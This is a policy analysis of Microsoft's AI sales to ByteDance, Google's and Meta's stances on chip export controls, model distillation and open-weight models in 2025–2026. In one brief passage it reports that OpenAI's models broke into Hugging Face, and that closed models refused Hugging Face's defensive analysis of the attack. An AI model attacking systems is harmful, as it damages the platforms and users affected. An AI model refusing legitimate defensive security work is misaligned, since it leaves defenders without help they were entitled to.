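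Most of what is known about Microsoft's AI sales to Chinese companies comes from press reports citing unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, mostly on OpenAI's models, and that it had generally been Microsoft's largest AI customer in recent years. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to sell directly to Chinese companies because they fear that buyers would steal their technology or use it to cause harm. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own policy on reselling the models in China, and it has chosen to sell them there. It does not offer Anthropic's models to Chinese customers.

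Bloomberg also had records of an internal sales meeting in July 2025. Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told staff that Azure's AI revenue in China had roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, after growing about 400% the year before, according to Bianews' *微软在中国拓展AI业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report. He described Microsoft as the company that connects the US and Chinese AI industries. Microsoft had not commented publicly on the report when the summary appeared.

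The business is a small part of Microsoft's total. The company said in 2024 that China brought in 1.5% of its revenue, which would have been a little under $4 billion that year. Within China, though, the business seems to matter a great deal. *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that Microsoft had closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures there in five years and considered leaving the country in 2023. Three people familiar with the matter said it stayed because it had a profitable business serving firms like ByteDance, which need Western technology to run their operations abroad. Two of them also mentioned access to Chinese engineers. A spokesperson did not address questions about those deliberations but said Microsoft remained committed to the Chinese market.

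On 18 November 2026 The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more, again mainly on OpenAI's models. Its sources were two people with knowledge of the talks. According to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), the same people said OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in recent months about Chinese firms distilling its models. An earlier press report had alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, trained new models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

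The Information did not report that ByteDance had distilled anything. But ByteDance develops its own AI models, and a large Azure contract would give it many answers that it could use to train them. Microsoft reportedly believes that ByteDance uses the models mainly for tasks such as writing software, according to *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because thousands of programming questions with good answers could come from ordinary software development and still be useful for training a coding model. To tell the two apart, Microsoft would have to monitor closely how ByteDance uses the service. Otherwise, it would have to rely on contract terms that it would struggle to enforce inside ByteDance.

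John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected on the day the story appeared. In a committee press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), he called it unacceptable for a company with crucial Pentagon contracts to supply advanced technology to ByteDance, which he said works hand in hand with the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that American technology companies should not be "playing both sides of the U.S-China ...". His committee asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing.

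Moolenaar's objection is strongest on distillation. A government can stop a cloud service at any time, which makes it a safer export than a chip, but stopping the service doesn't undo the training of a model that has already learned from its answers. His accusation about the Communist Party is broader, and the press release contains no evidence that ByteDance has used Microsoft's services for the Chinese state. The sales appear to be lawful, although it is unclear whether the remote-access rule of November 2026 could apply to the heaviest users.

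Microsoft does not appear to have answered Moolenaar in public. It could defend itself with Smith's own reasoning. He told the Senate that the AI race would depend on whose technology the world adopts, and ByteDance is paying an American supplier when it builds on American models. But Smith was speaking of countries outside China, and in February 2025 he had asked the government to keep safeguards that stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. If Microsoft thinks ByteDance is not such an adversary, it has not explained why. OpenAI, which made the models and knows their value best, has adopted a different policy.

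The new contract was still unsigned on 19 November, according to 吕, and ByteDance had not responded to questions. Neither company appears to have announced a deal since. The existing business, which Yicai put at close to $1 billion a year, does not depend on the new contract.

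## Google and Meta: what they have said and what they do

Google and Meta have said less than Microsoft about chip exports. Google's criticism of the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 was short and general, and Meta was mainly defending its freedom to publish open-weight models. But in August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, bluntly opposed restricting Americans' access to Chinese models.

### Google on the Diffusion Rule

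In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI plan. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March, is 12 pages long and has two paragraphs on export controls. Google supported the national security goals of the Diffusion Rule but objected to its "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", which it thought could hurt American competitiveness.

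Google did not explain what these burdens were or give any figures. The rule's limits on where a company could put its chips were less of a burden for the biggest cloud companies than for smaller rivals, so Google's complaint needed more support than it gave. The company promised a fuller analysis by the 15 May comment deadline, but the Bureau of Industry and Security began to rescind the rule on 13 May.

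EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025) contrasted Google's complaint with Microsoft's January statement that it could comply fully. That contrast was out of date by March, because Microsoft's Brad Smith had attacked the country caps two weeks before Google's proposal. But the two companies still asked for different things.

| Issue | Microsoft | Google |
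|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | Customers in Tier Two countries cannot count on future supply | American cloud companies carry too much of the burden |
| Country caps | Remove them | Not mentioned |
| Security standards for datacenters | Keep them | Not mentioned |
| Commerce Department | More resources, faster approvals, more action against smugglers | The same, plus AI tools for monitoring supply chains |
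| Foreign governments | Finance to help poorer countries buy American technology | Diplomacy to promote American AI and improve compliance with the controls |

Smith argued on behalf of foreign customers, while Google spoke more openly about the cost to companies like itself. Fortune (2025) concluded that Google disliked the rule altogether. That is a fair reading of the tone, but Google asked for "balanced" controls and did not call for repeal. Google never mentioned the tiers, so its submission does not show whether the company would have accepted caps with less paperwork.

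Google also did not ask for limits on Chinese AI models. The submission mentions China only in a passage about patents. According to Fortune, that same month OpenAI proposed a worldwide ban on Huawei chips and on some Chinese models, and Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales to Tier Two countries.

Later in 2025 Google took no position on the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Its interests were mixed. Google buys Nvidia chips for its cloud customers, so priority would have been useful, but it also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and depends less on Nvidia than many rivals do. If it wanted to sell powerful TPUs abroad, it could have faced the same restrictions as Nvidia. These interests might explain why Google took no position, but they don't show what it thought of the bill.

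### Google's Chinese customers

In July 2026 Google and OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). The Pentagon lists the three parent companies for alleged links to the Chinese military. The sales broke no US law, as The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) points out, although the word "blacklisted" makes them sound illegal.

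Google replied that it offers its AI products in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. It also conceded that geographic limits alone are easy to get around, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation.

The other two big American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, handle such customers differently. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, though it admits that the ban is hard to enforce. OpenAI does not serve customers inside China, but it accepts Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its terms, a looser policy than Bloomberg's June report on Microsoft had suggested. In June OpenAI cut off users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation and told the US government.

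Google's approach is much more permissive than the American rules on chips, which depend on who owns the buyer. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would need a licence to buy an advanced American chip, but it can pay to use a Google model that runs on thousands of them. It is unclear whether the remote-access rule of November 2026 covers such use, and equally unclear whether it covers Microsoft's sales to ByteDance.

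Google's concession about geography could support either side of the argument over a stricter ban. If a Chinese company can easily pretend to be somewhere else, a stricter ban would stop only the customers who identify themselves honestly. But those customers are also the easiest to refuse, and Google has chosen to serve them.

### Distillation of Gemini

Google has a strong commercial reason to worry about what such customers do with its models' answers. Google Cloud sells distillation tools, but Google's terms of service prohibit distilling Gemini without permission. In February 2026, Google reported that its security staff and Google DeepMind had disrupted attempts to do so.

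In a blog post about the findings, Google (2026) described frequent attempts by private companies "all over the world" and did not single out China. It called the attempts a form of corporate espionage and said it had closed the accounts involved and strengthened Gemini's defences.

By December, Chinese developers were rushing to distill the newest Gemini models because OpenAI and Anthropic had cracked down on similar attempts, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Google DeepMind noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand, banned suspicious accounts and began preparing further countermeasures, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*. Google had not commented publicly when the summary appeared.

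If the report is right, one company's defences can shift the problem to its competitors. That would be a reason for developers to share evidence, or for a common rule. The report does not name the Chinese firms involved, so it does not connect the activity to Google's customers in Singapore. Closing those customers' accounts might protect Gemini a little, but it would not affect a developer using false identities.

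### The open-weights letter

Google, Meta and Microsoft have come closest to a joint position in an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 companies to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

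The timing suggested a message about China, because reports had appeared four days earlier that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Forlini (2026) asked whether the companies' support was genuine in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

But the letter never mentions China or any Chinese developer. The signatories argue for an American open-weight industry, which would give start-ups cheaper models and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. Their reasoning counts against a ban on Chinese models, since it would restrict open models, but the word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions. A company could sign the letter and later support a ban on a particular Chinese model, so Google's signature does not establish its position on such bans.

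The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, needed such models after OpenAI's models broke into it in July 2026. It tried to analyze the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused on security grounds, Axios reported, so it used open models on its own machines. This shows that open models can be useful to defenders, although it doesn't show that the models have to be Chinese.

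The letter's position on distillation suits Google well. It defends the technique as a normal way to improve models but accepts "targeted" legal action against unlawful attempts to copy closed ones. Google's own terms draw a similar line. Google also has a commercial interest in both closed and open models, because it keeps its best models closed but, as a cloud company, can sell customers the computing power they need to run open ones.

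### Meta's argument for open models

Meta took up the subject before DeepSeek became famous. In 2024 it told a US government agency that limits on open releases would let other countries take the lead, The Decoder reported. That November, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that open models could help the United States stay ahead. He expected one open standard to spread through the world's technology and finance, much as Android did on phones, and warned that it might be China's, according to Fortune (2024).

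("Open source" is Meta's own term. The Open Source Initiative objects to it because Meta restricts how people may use its models, so "open-weight" is more accurate.)

In early January 2025, Zuckerberg called DeepSeek's model "very advanced" on Joe Rogan's podcast, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Two months later, in its submission on the national AI plan, Meta warned that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, which quotes the submission, observed that Meta was using DeepSeek to justify policies it already wanted.

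Meta was talking about exports of American models, not about chips or imports of Chinese models. The Diffusion Rule had exempted open weights, so Meta was asking to keep a freedom it already had. The AI Alliance (2025), an industry group that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, made the same request.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete. If American developers could not publish their weights, users abroad who want to run a model themselves would have to choose a non-American one. But Chinese developers gained their strong position while American companies were free to compete. By November 2026 the House chairmen could not find an American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and quality. The law had not stopped Meta from making one, and for part of that period Meta had chosen to keep its new models closed.

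### Llama and the Chinese military

The main objection to Meta's policy is that America's adversaries can use open models too. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this showed the need for a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing open weights, according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*.

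TweakTown's *Meta gives US government its powerful AI* noted that Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama. Within days of the Reuters story, Clegg announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Platformer found that Meta's March 2025 submission did not mention the Chinese case.

A licence term is a weak defence against foreign military use. Meta can refuse to do business with a company that breaks its terms, but it has little power over a foreign army that has already downloaded the weights. Clegg's announcement gave the American military access to the same technology, which may have reduced China's advantage but did nothing to prevent the use that Reuters described.

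A better reply is that keeping Llama closed would now achieve little, because Chinese military researchers can use strong Chinese models instead. This argument holds only while American open models are no better than Chinese ones. If Meta made the world's best open model, as Zuckerberg wants, the Chinese military could download it.

### Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay

Meta's fullest statement on both chips and Chinese models is Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta published on 10 August 2026. He supports chip controls with little qualification. He argues that AI companies copy each other's advances within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. He believes the controls have slowed foreign developers and should continue.

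Zuckerberg offers no evidence that the controls have worked. He also does not discuss chip sales to friendly countries, so his view of the Diffusion Rule's tiers is unclear from the essay. Meta, like Google, had taken no position on the GAIN AI Act. Meta has little to lose by supporting controls on sales to China, since it competes with Chinese developers and does not depend on selling them chips.

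But he does not consider limits on foreign open models, including Chinese ones, "an effective solution". He argues that they would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power in fewer companies. He would rather make American open models the best in the world by removing restrictions on the data developers can train on.

These two positions are consistent, because chip controls slow foreign developers, while a ban on using their models mainly affects American users and leaves the developers free to continue. But Zuckerberg does not address the fear that a Chinese model might contain hidden behaviour, which was one of the House chairmen's main concerns three months later.

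His view of distillation is harder to reconcile with chip controls. He wants the law to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The House chairmen blame distillation for much of China's progress, so a broad version of it could help Chinese developers make up for the chips they cannot buy. Unlike the letter Meta had signed in July, the essay does not distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

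Meta may have a commercial reason for wanting the broader rule. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that is behind has more to gain from learning from its rivals' answers. Google has more to lose because others are trying to copy its Gemini models.

Zuckerberg also disagrees with Smith about how Washington should handle new American models. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, Smith asked for clear rules that businesses could plan around. Zuckerberg prefers close cooperation to "a rigid process and review timeline". He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so officials can fix weaknesses in critical systems without delaying the release. This could be quicker, but it would give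 foreign customers little of the certainty Smith asked for.

### What Meta releases now

Meta built its reputation for openness on Llama, which it first released in February 2023. Zuckerberg later became more cautious. In April 2026, sources told Axios that Meta would publish open versions of its next models but keep some of the largest to itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a hedge meant to attract outside developers without giving away Meta's biggest advantages.

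Meta resumed open releases on the day of Zuckerberg's essay with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop and distilled from Muse Spark, its larger closed model. Its plans for the larger model are less clear. Nolan reported that Meta intended to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported that a version of Muse Spark was expected within weeks. But Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) reported that Muse Spark would stay closed.

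Meta has less revenue to lose from releasing its models openly than OpenAI or Anthropic, which rely largely on selling access to theirs. Meta can put AI into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where it already has billions of users. Free models can also attract outside developers and push down its rivals' prices.

This does not fully explain Zuckerberg's opposition to limits on Chinese models. DeepSeek and Moonshot compete directly with Meta's open models, and a ban would remove them from much of Meta's home market. Zuckerberg may believe that a ban would fail. He may also fear that rules written for Chinese open models would later be extended to American ones, which Meta had been trying to prevent since before DeepSeek became famous.
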